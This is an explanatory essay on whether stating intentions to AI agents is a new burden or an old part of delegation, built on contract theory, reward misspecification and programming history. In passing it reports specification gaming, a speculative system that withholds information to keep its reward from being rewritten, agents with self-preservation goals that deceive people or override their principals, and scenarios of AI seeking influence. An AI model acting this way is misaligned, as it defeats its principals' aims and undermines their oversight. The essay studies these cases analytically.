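# Is the Need to Specify Human Intentions for AI Systems New, or Was It Always Part of Delegating Work?

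## What it means to specify an intention when handing over work

Delegation means handing a task to another party that will make at least some of the decisions in carrying it out. A solicitor delegates when she asks a junior to draft a letter, and so does a homeowner who hires a builder. The principal is the person or organisation that hands over the task. The recipient carries it out, and may be an employee, a contractor, a computer program or an AI system. Economists call the recipient an "agent", but the word is now also used in "AI agent", which means an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language and acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

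The intention is what the principal wants from the task. It includes both what they have in mind when asking and what they would say about cases they have not thought of. A homeowner, for example, has probably never considered which way the bathroom door should open, but would still object if it hit the basin. A specification is any statement of what the principal wants, such as a spoken remark, a forty-page contract, or a set of automatic tests.

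People who hand work to AI agents put a lot of effort into such statements, but they disagree about whether this effort is new. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* that the problem of getting an intention across "existed long before AI". He points to the documents each trade invented for it, such as the software developer's requirements document, the film director's shot list and the Marines' five-paragraph order. The opposing view is that nobody ever briefed a competent colleague the way people now brief a machine, because the colleague supplied most of what the instruction left out.

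### Saying something, saying everything, saying it formally

Part of the disagreement is about what "specification" means. The claim that "specification was always required" has at least three readings, which differ greatly in what the principal would have to do.

On the weakest reading, the principal must convey something of what they want. This seems hard to deny, since nobody has handed over a task if the recipient learns nothing about it. Mollick's documents specify intentions in this sense. He calls them all attempts to get "what's in one person's head into someone else's actions", and a document can do that well while leaving out a great deal.

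On a much stronger reading, the principal must state every case that matters, and any omission counts as a failure of specification, even if the recipient could easily have worked out the answer. A patient principal might manage this when asking someone to add a short list of numbers, but nobody could when asking for a bathroom. The agreement with the builder therefore remains what economists call an incomplete contract, one that does not say what should happen in every circumstance.

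Programmers often take specifying an intention to mean stating it formally, in a notation with fixed meaning, so that a machine can check or execute it without judgement. Haskell for all, a programming blog, applies this view to coding agents, arguing that their users cannot escape the "narrow interfaces" of code and can only change the form of the labour.

It is easy to confuse a formal specification with a complete one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) orders formal specifications by how much they cover. A test fixes the right output for one input and leaves every other input open. A code contract is a condition that the computer checks each time the program runs. With a logical contract, a separate program called a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for all possible inputs. The most complete specifications are written in special-purpose languages, and a machine can generate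 the program from them. All of these are formal, even the single test, which covers almost nothing. A long legal contract in English, on the other hand, may try to provide for every contingency without containing one line that a machine could check. Livshits notes in *The Specification Spectrum* that a full formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

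People can argue at length about whether specifying intentions is new without contradicting each other, because they use "specify" in different senses. A manager who says that she has always had to brief her staff means telling them something about what she wants. An engineer who answers that no one ever listed every odd case for a colleague is talking about a complete description. Someone who wants conditions that a machine can check is raising a separate issue, how the intention is written down, and has not yet taken either side.

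### "Remove duplicates from this list"

Even a very small task can be ambiguous. If a principal asks someone to remove the duplicates from the list [1,2,3,2,4], the result could be [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of the 2, or [1,3,4], which drops the 2 entirely because it occurred more than once.

Both results can be useful. Someone mailing a newsletter wants one copy of each address. Someone checking serial numbers may want every repeated number removed, because a repeat means that at least one of the entries is wrong and the checker can't tell which.

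The example comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises for testing systems that write code. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) use it in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* to show how a description can leave its writer's intention unclear. They say that the programmer intended [1,3,4], but that it is not uncommon to expect the other result.

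Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give a definition that fits the case exactly. Take a request R and the set of all its plausible interpretations. Each interpretation I corresponds to a function F_I, which turns an input into an output. R is ambiguous, for the purpose of writing code, only when two interpretations I and I′ exist such that, for some input x,

F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x).

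The condition is met if the two meanings of "remove duplicates" give different results on at least one input, and they do on [1,2,3,2,4]. Both leave a list without repeats, such as [1,2,3], unchanged, so a principal who tests the finished work only on such a list will find nothing wrong, whichever meaning the recipient chose.

### Three ways for an instruction to fall short

An instruction is ambiguous if it has more than one reading, as "remove duplicates" does.

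An instruction is underspecified if it doesn't cover a case that matters. Suppose the task is to remove duplicates from a list of dates, and one entry reads "3/8/2006" while another reads "Mar 8, 2006". The principal hasn't said whether these are duplicates, or more generally what makes two entries the same, and the word "remove" doesn't settle it. Such a gap need not involve any mistake. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, a 2026 paper on large language models (LLMs) and the documents that govern how network devices exchange messages, defines underspecification in a way that allows every individual statement to be correct while the text as a whole leaves a permitted situation undecided.

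An instruction can also be a plain misstatement, which has only one reading and covers the case but is wrong. For example, a principal who wants each customer's current address from a file that runs from oldest to newest might write "keep the first entry for each customer". The result will be a list of each customer's oldest address. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* describes a specification of this kind as precise in exactly the wrong way: "it says what you wrote, not what you meant." Formal notation does not prevent such errors. Lahiri mentions formal specifications containing copy-paste errors that human reviewers had missed.

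Software engineers have long distinguished between incorrect, ambiguous and incomplete requirements. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* lists these as separate types of defect, based on the qualities that IEEE 830, an engineering standard, sets out for a requirements document.

Elsewhere the terms are much less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Jane's sister will come to visit", which people sometimes call ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, though theorists in many fields prefer to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the language itself and underspecification as a property of how a request relates to its context, so the same words can be sufficient in one office and insufficient in another. *LHAW* (2026) separates the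 two by whether the recipient could finish the task. An ambiguous request permits several complete answers, whereas an underspecified one lacks information the task needs to succeed.

Other papers treat one category as a type of the other. *AM-Bench* (2026) treats missing information and ambiguous information as two forms of underspecification. Yang and colleagues do the reverse and count omitted detail, which they call vagueness, as a type of ambiguity. One of their examples is a request for the product of a number's digits that does not specify whether to include all the digits or only the odd ones. For 3526, the answer is 180 with all the digits and 15 with only the odd ones. A result about "ambiguous" requests in one paper may therefore concern requests that another paper would call underspecified.

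### What a recipient can do about a gap

The recipient can ask the person who handed over the work to decide. Asking causes a delay and an interruption, and it only works if the recipient has noticed that there is something to ask about.

The recipient can also infer the answer from what the list is for, what the principal wanted last time, and what would be absurd. Or a default rule or custom may settle such cases for everyone, so that nobody has to consider what this particular principal wants. Finally, the recipient can follow the letter of the instruction and do only what its words cover.

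Following an instruction literally does not yield an answer for every kind of fault in it. Endres and colleagues point out that both meanings of "remove duplicates" fit a literal reading, so a recipient who reads it literally still has to pick one. With the two dates, a literal reading could mean leaving both entries alone because their characters differ. With the misstated address instruction, a literal reading gives a definite but wrong result. Asking is not much use there, since nothing in the instruction suggests a need to ask. Only a recipient who knows what the addresses are for has a chance of catching the mistake.

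A recipient can also combine these courses of action by inferring an answer, carrying on, and telling the principal which assumption it made. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out research, sorts replies to unclear requests by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing the problem. An agent in the last group has still settled on an interpretation without telling anyone.

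How readily a recipient should stop and ask is a matter of judgement. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) want AI agents to recognise when a request breaks no rule but is unclear enough in context to justify challenging the principal or asking a human to confirm. They also distinguish narrow tasks, which the recipient carries out to a strict specification, from open-ended ones, where it has authority to break up the objective and pursue its own goals along the way. Open-ended tasks leave many more gaps, most of which the principal never hears about.

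### The same request, four recipients

Suppose first that the request goes to an employee. She knows that the list feeds the newsletter, because she sent out the last one, and she returns [1,2,3,4] without noticing that there was a choice. If the list were unfamiliar, she could ask, but she might not. Tomašev and colleagues describe how senior people give under-specified requests because they wrongly assume that a junior knows what they know, and how a large difference in rank can keep the junior from speaking up.

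A contractor who cleans data for many clients has less context and works from a written order. He is likely to rely on the custom of his trade, which may be that "removing duplicates" leaves one copy of each entry. If a mistake would be hard to undo, he might ask the client before he starts. If the client later complains, he may well point to the exact wording of the order, but that wording fits both what he did and what the client wanted.

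Before a conventional program can act on a request, somebody has to turn it into a command, and the programmer has already decided what that command does. According to Microsoft's *Filter for unique values or remove duplicate values*, Excel keeps the first occurrence of a value and removes the identical ones after it, which gives [1,2,3,4]. The two dates from earlier both stay, because Excel compares what appears in the cell. For the same reason, 1.00 and 1 are not duplicates, but two different formulas that display the same result are, according to Microsoft's *Filter for or remove duplicate values*, the help page for the Mac version.

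Other programs have different rules for removing duplicates. pandas, a Python library for handling tables, makes the rule a setting. Given [1,2,3,2,4], it keeps the first copy of each value by default and returns [1,2,3,4]. It can also keep the last copy, which gives [1,3,2,4], or drop every copy of a repeated value, which gives [1,3,4]. GNU coreutils' *uniq(1)*, an old command for removing repeated lines, detects repeats only when they are adjacent, according to its manual page, so it returns all five numbers when each is on its own line. These programs have no gaps in their instructions to fill when they run, because their rules are already set. The person who picks the command needs to know its rule, because they are choosing that rule whether they know it or not. Tomašev and colleagues would hardly call this delegation, since they normally reserve the word for tasks above the level of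 a simple subroutine.

The AI agent accepts the sentence as the principal typed it, and in principle it has the same options as the employee. It could ask which result the principal wants, or it could open the other files in the folder, find the newsletter template and infer the answer. Lahiri reports that a language model given only the bare request typically writes a line of code that keeps one copy of each number. He regards this as pattern-matching against training data, with no connection to what this particular user meant. A kinder description would be that the model is following custom, much like the contractor. The code runs and looks right, so a principal who wanted [1,3,4] will discover the mistake only by inspecting the output or by writing down a condition that a machine can check.

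### Four views

Mollick and others hold that people delegating work have always had to specify what they want, and that AI agents have only exposed a requirement good managers already knew. Others argue that the requirement came with machines, because human recipients had always filled in what the instructions left out and programs could not. Some expect it to disappear again, now that AI systems understand ordinary language well enough to fill the gaps themselves. But Lahiri argues that formal statements matter more than before, because AI systems produce work faster than people can read it.

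## The view that every delegation required it

Mollick defends this view from the experience of managers, but economics offers a more exact version. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that AI researchers have run into a problem that economists and lawyers have studied for decades. They write that the AI alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, has a "clear analogue" in the principal-agent problem. In the principal-agent problem, a principal gives work to an agent who has their own interests and knows things the principal does not. The principal has to find terms under which the agent will still do the work as intended.

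With an AI system, the terms are the reward function, a formula that defines success by scoring the system's behaviour during training. The formula may give the right score only in the situations its designers thought about. OpenAI, for example, rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system collected points by circling the targets and never finished the race. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

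### The complete contingent contract

Economists start from an ideal called the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the recipient's reward, w(a, s), for every action a in every state of the world s. A homeowner's complete contract with her builder would set the payment for finishing on time in dry weather, for finishing late because the tiles arrived broken, for finding asbestos and carrying on regardless, and so on. If every payment is set correctly, the builder does best for himself by doing what the homeowner would have chosen in each case.

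A reward function R(s, a) has the same form, since it also assigns a value to each combination of state and action. A perfect reward function would do for an AI system what the complete contract does for the builder.

Nobody can write either. Just twenty circumstances that may or may not hold, such as rain or a cracked pipe, combine into more than a million states, and each state needs a payment for everything the builder might do in it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that a contract can look complete and still miss what both sides meant. Their example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party intends the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

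### Why contracts and reward functions both have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons that economists give for incomplete contracts with reasons why designers get reward functions wrong:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody can think of every contingency | Bounded rationality, which leads to harmful side effects |
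| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Engineering and design cost too much |
| Non-contractibility: an enforcer cannot verify the matter, or nobody can describe it clearly | Non-implementability: no known method can make a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the rewards |
| The parties plan to let a third party fill the gap if they fall out | A third party fills the gap |
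| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding and reward preservation |

Bounded rationality is the most familiar reason instructions are incomplete. The homeowner doesn't foresee the asbestos, and OpenAI's designers didn't foresee the circling boat. Even when people can foresee an unlikely case, working out the right answer for it takes effort, and at some point both lawyers and engineers decide that the next case isn't worth it.

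Non-contractibility is the problem that some things matter but can't be written into an enforceable contract. A homeowner may care a great deal that the builder is considerate to the neighbours, but a court would struggle to check it. An AI designer has the same problem when she knows what she wants from a system but has no training method that would teach it.

People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may prefer to renegotiate later, when they expect to know more, much as a company may release an AI system and adjust its rewards after seeing how it behaves. The company could instead learn more before the release, so it is choosing how much misalignment to risk. The parties may also leave a question to a judge, who will know what happened. This fits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's conjecture that any robust solution to misalignment will need AI systems to draw on norms from outside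 their reward functions.

The analogy is weakest for strategic behaviour. A builder who knows of a likely problem may keep quiet about it while negotiating, because raising it would weaken his position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that designers and machines do not bargain like this, but offer two substitutes. In adversarial blinding, designers hide some information from a system so that what it learns carries over better to new settings. In reward preservation, which is more speculative, a capable system predicts that people will rewrite its reward function and withholds information to prevent this.

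Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification, like incompleteness in contracts, is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This is good evidence that the gap is old. It also counts against the strongest reading of "specification was always required", that the principal must state every case that matters, because it implies that no principal has ever done so for any recipient.

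### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists have shown that when principals cannot specify everything they want, rewarding the parts they can measure can make things worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests did not cover.

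Some invented numbers show how the model works. A teacher divides her time between drilling for the test, t₁ hours a week, and teaching pupils to think for themselves, t₂ hours. The school can measure only the results of the drilling. The teacher enjoys some teaching, but each hour on one activity makes an hour on the other more tiring. Her personal cost is

C(t₁, t₂) = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂).

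On top of her salary, the school pays a bonus of α for each hour's worth of test results. She adds hours to each activity until one more would cost her exactly what it earns her:

t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 = α (drilling)

½t₁ + t₂ − 6 = 0 (thinking)

Suppose that an hour of drilling is worth 1 to the school and an hour of thinking is worth 3, so that the total value is t₁ + 3t₂. Solving the two equations for three sizes of bonus gives:

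| Bonus α | Hours of drilling | Hours of thinking | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the largest bonus, the teacher works 50% longer and the measured results triple, but the school gets 25% less of what it values, even before it pays the bonus. Anyone who looked only at test scores would think the scheme had succeeded.

The result depends on the numbers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a positive bonus is a mistake when

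B₁ < B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more drilling, and B₂ is the value of a little more thinking. C₁₂ measures how much an hour of drilling raises the cost of an hour of thinking, and C₂₂ measures how much each hour of thinking raises the cost of the next. Here the condition is 1 < 3 × ½, which holds. If an hour of thinking were worth less than two hours of drilling, some bonus would be worthwhile. If the two activities made each other easier, the case for a bonus would be even stronger.

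Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure when the work is finished more easily than how carefully it was done. They prove that a flat fee is the best contract when the job is worthless without that care and the builder can shift his effort freely between speed and care. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void any deadline.

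### The same structure in a reward function

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to AI systems. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Driving a car is more obviously several tasks, but some are harder to capture in a formula than others. A designer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows.

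Suppose a self-driving car saves four minutes on a trip by pushing into gaps. Its reward function gives one point for each minute saved and subtracts three points for pushing in, based on a rough measure of courtesy. Pushing in gains one point overall, so training favours it. If the designers cut the reward for speed to half a point a minute, pushing in loses one point overall, and training favours courteous driving instead. The designers have deliberately weakened the reward for something they could measure well, as the school does when it keeps the bonus small.

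However, the teacher's case differs from that of an AI system, even though the same mathematics applies to both. The teacher knows that the school wants pupils who can think, but the bonus draws her away from that goal. Her case is mainly about motive, whereas the dispute over specification is mainly about communicating an intention. In a system that learns only from its reward function, the two can't be separated, because the function provides both its information about the goal and its motivation to pursue it.

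This also limits what designers can borrow. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a specific incentive for it, which is why a flat salary works for the teacher. If designers gave every behaviour the same reward, a system with no prior training would learn nothing. A language model starts with more, because it has absorbed many signals about norms and values from its training text, as Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) observe in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*.

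### A recipient with no interests of its own

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) goes further and defines AI alignment as a principal-agent problem. On his definition, the problem can arise when a person delegates a task to an AI system whose objective function (the mathematical statement of what it optimises) differs from what the person really wants, or when one side has information that the other lacks.

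He describes three "axes" along which things can go wrong. The objectives axis concerns how well the formula captures the goal. The information axis concerns how far people can observe and verify what the system does. A system with a perfect objective may still fail because nobody can check its output. The principals axis concerns whose goals count. A predictive policing system trained on biased arrest records may suit the police who bought it but harm the communities it sends them to, which have the least power to correct it.

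LaCroix had already drawn the parallel in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022). In one of his examples, a car owner wants a mechanic to make all the necessary repairs and no others, but the mechanic may want to run up the bill. The problem is their conflicting interests more than any failure by the owner to explain what she wants.

LaCroix himself emphasises a difference between people and AI systems. People come to a job with interests of their own, but an AI system, he argues, has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into it. Between people, he says, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If the owner could see everything the mechanic sees, she could in theory write a contract that kept him honest despite their conflicting interests. Even a mechanic who wanted exactly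 what she wants could do the wrong repair because he lacked information. With an AI system, by contrast, a faulty objective can create the whole conflict on its own.

If LaCroix is right, the two problems have the same structure, but specification matters much more in the AI case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same difference but think it is smaller than it looks. They write that a designer and a system share a goal in principle, but once training begins on a formula that departs from what the designer wants, their goals differ.

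### Briefing a machine as ordinary management

Most people who use AI agents write instructions rather than reward functions, and the argument about instructions rests on practice. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes giving a class, mostly executive MBAs, four days to create a startup with AI tools. Many of the students worked as doctors or managers, and few had written code. He estimates that they got about ten times as far as his students got in a whole semester before AI.

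He credits this to skills they already had, such as scoping a problem, defining what they wanted delivered, and noticing when a financial model or a medical report was wrong. He argues that good delegation documents answer much the same questions in every field. They explain the aim and the reason for it, the limits of the recipient's authority, what a finished job looks like, and what the recipient should check before handing over the work. He reports that documents written for people also work remarkably well as instructions to AI systems.

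The class is weak evidence for the claim about skill. Mollick compares students who had AI tools with earlier students who had none, so the tools could explain most of the difference. A better test would give the same tools to people who are bad at delegating.

His post also describes a task that needed hardly any specification. He asked a coding agent for an original adventure game in the style of the 1980s, told it to ask no questions, and got a playable game. He explains that he didn't need anything specific, whereas real work usually requires a particular result. Likewise, a homeowner who would be happy with any bathroom can give a builder a very short brief.

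One reader objected in the comments that managers only think they know what they want, and that explaining a plan to someone often makes them rethink it. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on the goals of AI systems, makes the related point that a principal has to work out her goals before conveying them, and can fail at either step. Better recipients can help with the second step, but no recipient can discover a goal that the principal has not yet settled on, so the work of settling on goals looks equally old and equally hard to remove.

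### Why an old requirement would feel new

People who have delegated all their lives often experience the briefing of AI systems as new work, and anyone who thinks the requirement is old has to explain why. One explanation is that human recipients repaired bad instructions silently, so principals never saw what those instructions cost. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Instructions to people have always left out cases that mattered.
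2. Human recipients filled most of these gaps from context and custom, and seldom mentioned it.
3. A principal who sees only the finished work, and finds it right, concludes that the instruction was good enough.
4. An AI system that lacks the context fills the gap badly or not at all, and the fault appears in the result.

On this argument, AI has changed only what principals can see.

The research on incomplete contracts supports the first step well. For the second, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker, paid only to carry boxes, who walks around a vase that nobody mentioned. She does this because she expects to lose money, reputation or self-respect if she breaks it, and because law and custom add obligations that the written agreement leaves out. Contract theory offers no evidence for the third step, which is about what principals believe. Testing that step requires experiments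 on whether speakers overestimate how clearly they have spoken.

The fourth step depends on the system. When an AI agent guesses well, its guesses are no more noticeable than a good employee's. Lahiri's language model kept one copy of each number, and a user who wanted that would have had no reason to notice that the request had two meanings.

A harder problem is that the argument may prove too little. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, the principal knows from the start that he will forget some terms, so he hires a worker who can supply them with the help of society's courts and customs. Someone who thinks the requirement is new can accept the argument's first two steps and reply that the principal did not have to specify those terms.

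A defender can answer that somebody still had to settle each case, and that doing so took wages, training and institutions. The two sides then agree on nearly all the facts. They still disagree about whether "required" applies to the principal or to the arrangement as a whole.

### Do the economists' results carry over?

If delegating to an AI system poses the same problem as delegating to a person, what economists know about human delegation should help us understand delegation to AI. The economist Robin Hanson relied on this reasoning in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano fears that machine learning will make society ever better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, until human intentions no longer guide it. He also fears that some systems will come to seek influence for themselves.

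Hanson reads this as a prediction of enormous agency failure, meaning that principals get less of what they want from those they delegate to. Recipients can also earn "agency rents", extra rewards that come from knowing and doing things the principal cannot see. Hanson finds it plausible that both grow roughly in line with the work, so that a principal who gets twice as much done also loses about twice as much. According to Hanson, economists have not found that smarter recipients cause more trouble, other things being equal. They typically model recipients as perfectly rational and still find modest losses. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse by choosing more capable advisers. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should carry the burden of argument.

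Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, replied with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study settings with strong institutions, where someone punishes a recipient who behaves too outrageously. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI systems too.

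The examples do not show how common such betrayals were. A commenter noted the selection bias and suggested comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones. If the rates were similar, a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser would seem to matter less than Armstrong implies.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined the economic models. They first asked Christiano whether his scenario involves extreme agency rents, and he said it does not. He expects AI systems to grow rich from ordinary rents, and he expects the main danger to come later, from how those systems use their influence. The models cover what a recipient gains from a task but not what it does with those gains.

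Carlier and Davidson also found that the models rarely cover a recipient more capable than the principal. After searching at length and asking several contract theorists, they could name only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the recipient's. In most models, the principal also knows every action open to the recipient. These models therefore exclude the accident that worries many AI researchers, in which a system reaches its stated goal by a route nobody had considered.

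The economist Daniel Garrett described a principal who rewards a reduction in carbon dioxide, believing that capturing carbon is the only way to achieve it. She hasn't thought of a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but would indirectly kill everyone, so she may be offering a reward for that too. Garrett suggested that economists give little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. He warned against taking their silence to mean that such outcomes cannot happen.

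Hanson replied in the comments that he had made a claim about the burden of argument and had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents. He said that real delegation surely involves many principals who do not know what their agents might do. He argued that if models that leave this out failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had every reason to write better ones. He said the complaint that the models are brittle and limited could apply to any theory in any field. When told that models of unawareness teach little because their conclusions follow so directly, he replied that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow directly, and that it is still useful.

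Hanson is right that an obvious conclusion can be important, but his reply doesn't supply the missing models. Those models matter because the central example of underspecification is a case the principal never thought of. The theory of incomplete contracts lists such cases first, yet most of the models that yield modest losses exclude them by assumption. The exchange therefore doesn't undermine the claim that delegating to AI systems raises the same kind of problem as delegating to people, but it gives little reason to expect the losses to be similar in size.

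### What recent papers have done with the parallel

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, a designer writes the reward function. For many language models, developers now estimate it from people's choices. Stanczak and colleagues describe how evaluators compare two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x, and how a standard model turns their choices into scores r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

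Evaluators are equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal scores, and they prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73 per cent of the time. Developers fit the scores to a finite set of these choices and then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

Stanczak and colleagues treat the result as an incomplete contract between the model and its developer or user. The contract has gaps because the evaluators never saw some situations and because human values are hard to express as one number. A model may learn to write long answers because they score well, even when they do not help. The researchers argue that people face the same difficulties with each other every day and manage them through social norms, economic incentives and law. They recommend building on those institutions and letting the people affected help decide what the objectives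 leave open.

Other papers apply the parallel to questions beyond specification. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, use it to analyse who may be liable when someone delegates work to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends it to language models that delegate to one another, since each may have information the other lacks.

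That paper also cites evidence that AI agents acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people to pursue them. In an earlier experiment that pointed towards a similar conflict, *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, a simple online shopping task and found that agents built on either one overrode their principal's objectives. If AI systems do bring goals of their own to a task, the difference LaCroix draws between them and people becomes much smaller. The principal is then more like the car owner, who can describe exactly the repairs she wants and still be billed for others.

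## The view that the requirement came with machines

On this view, human recipients used to fill the gaps in an instruction without being asked, but computers could not supply anything the instructions left out. The principal therefore had to start specifying intentions fully and formally when computers arrived, decades before anyone handed work to an AI agent.

### Why a program needs every case settled

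Suppose a librarian tells a new assistant that late books cost 20 pence a day. When a borrower returns a book three days early, the assistant charges nothing. A programmer who turns the same rule into code might write

fine = 20 × (day returned − day due).

For the early book, this gives a fine of −60 pence, so the program pays the borrower. The librarian never said that early returns earn nothing, because anyone who knows what a fine is already knows that. The programmer has to specify it, for example by setting the fine to zero when the formula gives a negative number. She also has to decide what happens if the library was closed on the due date.

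A program does something in all these cases, whether or not anyone chose what it should do. It may stop with an error, or it may produce a number that looks like any other. The computer carries out each instruction according to its fixed meaning, so nothing will flag a negative fine as absurd. For the results to be right, somebody has to decide what happens in every case that can come up and write it in a notation the computer can execute. The librarian may never notice this, since she can talk to the programmer the way she talks to her assistant.

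### Dijkstra's defence of formal notation

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra writes that programmers had complained from the start about machines obeying instructions that a moment's thought would have shown to be mistaken. They hoped for more sensible machines. Better programming languages helped, because many silly mistakes now led to an error message instead of a wrong answer. But the machine remained what Dijkstra calls a "faithful slave", still able to carry out nonsensical instructions.

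Some people therefore proposed machines that would take instructions in English or Dutch. Such machines would be harder to build, but they would do some of their users' work. Dijkstra thinks this wrongly assumes that people and machines divide a fixed amount of work. Communicating is work too, and changing how they communicate can give both more to do. A programmer can write the library's rule as a one-line formula. Describing it in prose takes more text, and she then has to find out how the machine interpreted it.

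Dijkstra argues from the history of mathematics. He claims that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that algebra in the Muslim world died when mathematicians there went back to words. In his account, Europe avoided this because people like Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz designed symbols with a few simple rules. The rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language, and they let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He therefore regards formal notation as a privilege. In an earlier note, he objected to programming languages that imitate English, because a reader who knows the problem but not programming will be too easily satisfied by the familiar words.

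Dijkstra's history is sweeping, and historians would probably dispute much of it. It is also a problem for the view that the requirement came with machines, because Vieta and Leibniz wrote for people. If notation helped mathematicians reason centuries before computers existed, its value can't depend entirely on the recipient lacking common sense. Although Dijkstra's remarks about the faithful slave explain why a computer needs formal instructions, his remarks about algebra give people a reason to use formal notation whoever the recipient is.

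Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. People have since made them, but the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez thinks he was right that they are difficult to use. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), she examines a document that OpenAI says a coding agent can use to build a program called Symphony. Much of the document consists of database fields, formulas and passages that are close to code. Gonzalez takes this as a sign that prose turns into code once it is precise enough to build from. When she asked the coding agent Claude Code to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the simple test task of creating an empty repository.

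We can't tell from one attempt whether the document or the agent was at fault. Gonzalez mentions that the document is about a sixth as long as the version of the program that OpenAI supplies with it. It presumably left a lot for the agent to work out, so the failure could equally have come from the agent filling those gaps badly.

### The value of leaving things out

Others were arguing in the late 1970s that computers should be able to handle incomplete instructions. In *Informality in Program Specifications*, Balzer, Goldman and Wile studied many real software specifications written in ordinary English. These differed from formal specifications mainly because they gave only partial descriptions, which readers completed from the surrounding text. In a companion paper, *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding*, they explain that writers leave out what they believe the reader can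 infer.

Balzer and colleagues considered partial descriptions a strength because they are shorter and direct attention to what matters. A formal description needs every reference to be complete, and the clerical work this requires causes errors of its own. They also pointed out that people always begin with an informal idea of what they want. People can give that idea to the computer and let it help translate it into a formal description, or do the whole translation themselves.

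To test the idea, they built a prototype that turned informal specifications into formal ones. One test used a description from the manual for a system that routed messages to offices based on keywords in the text. The description left about 61 decisions to the reader. In 22 places it referred to something incompletely, and in 18 it named an operation but left out something the operation needed. For example, one sentence called for replacing all line feeds (the characters that start a new line) with spaces. The prototype had to infer that this meant the line feeds in the text of the current message, and that the plural meant repeating the operation for each one.

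For each gap, the prototype listed possible completions and tried the most likely one first. It then traced what the resulting program would do, using symbols in place of real messages. If the program broke a rule that every sensible program obeys, such as the rule that something must be produced before it is used, the prototype went back and tried another completion. It could ask the user about ambiguities it couldn't resolve.

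It got all but one of the decisions right. Before searching a message, the system had to strip out the punctuation, and the prototype then sent the offices the stripped version instead of the original. Balzer and colleagues say this happened because the prototype had no way to represent what an object was like before a change. A clerk in the mail room would have avoided the mistake because she would have known that people want the punctuation left in the messages they read.

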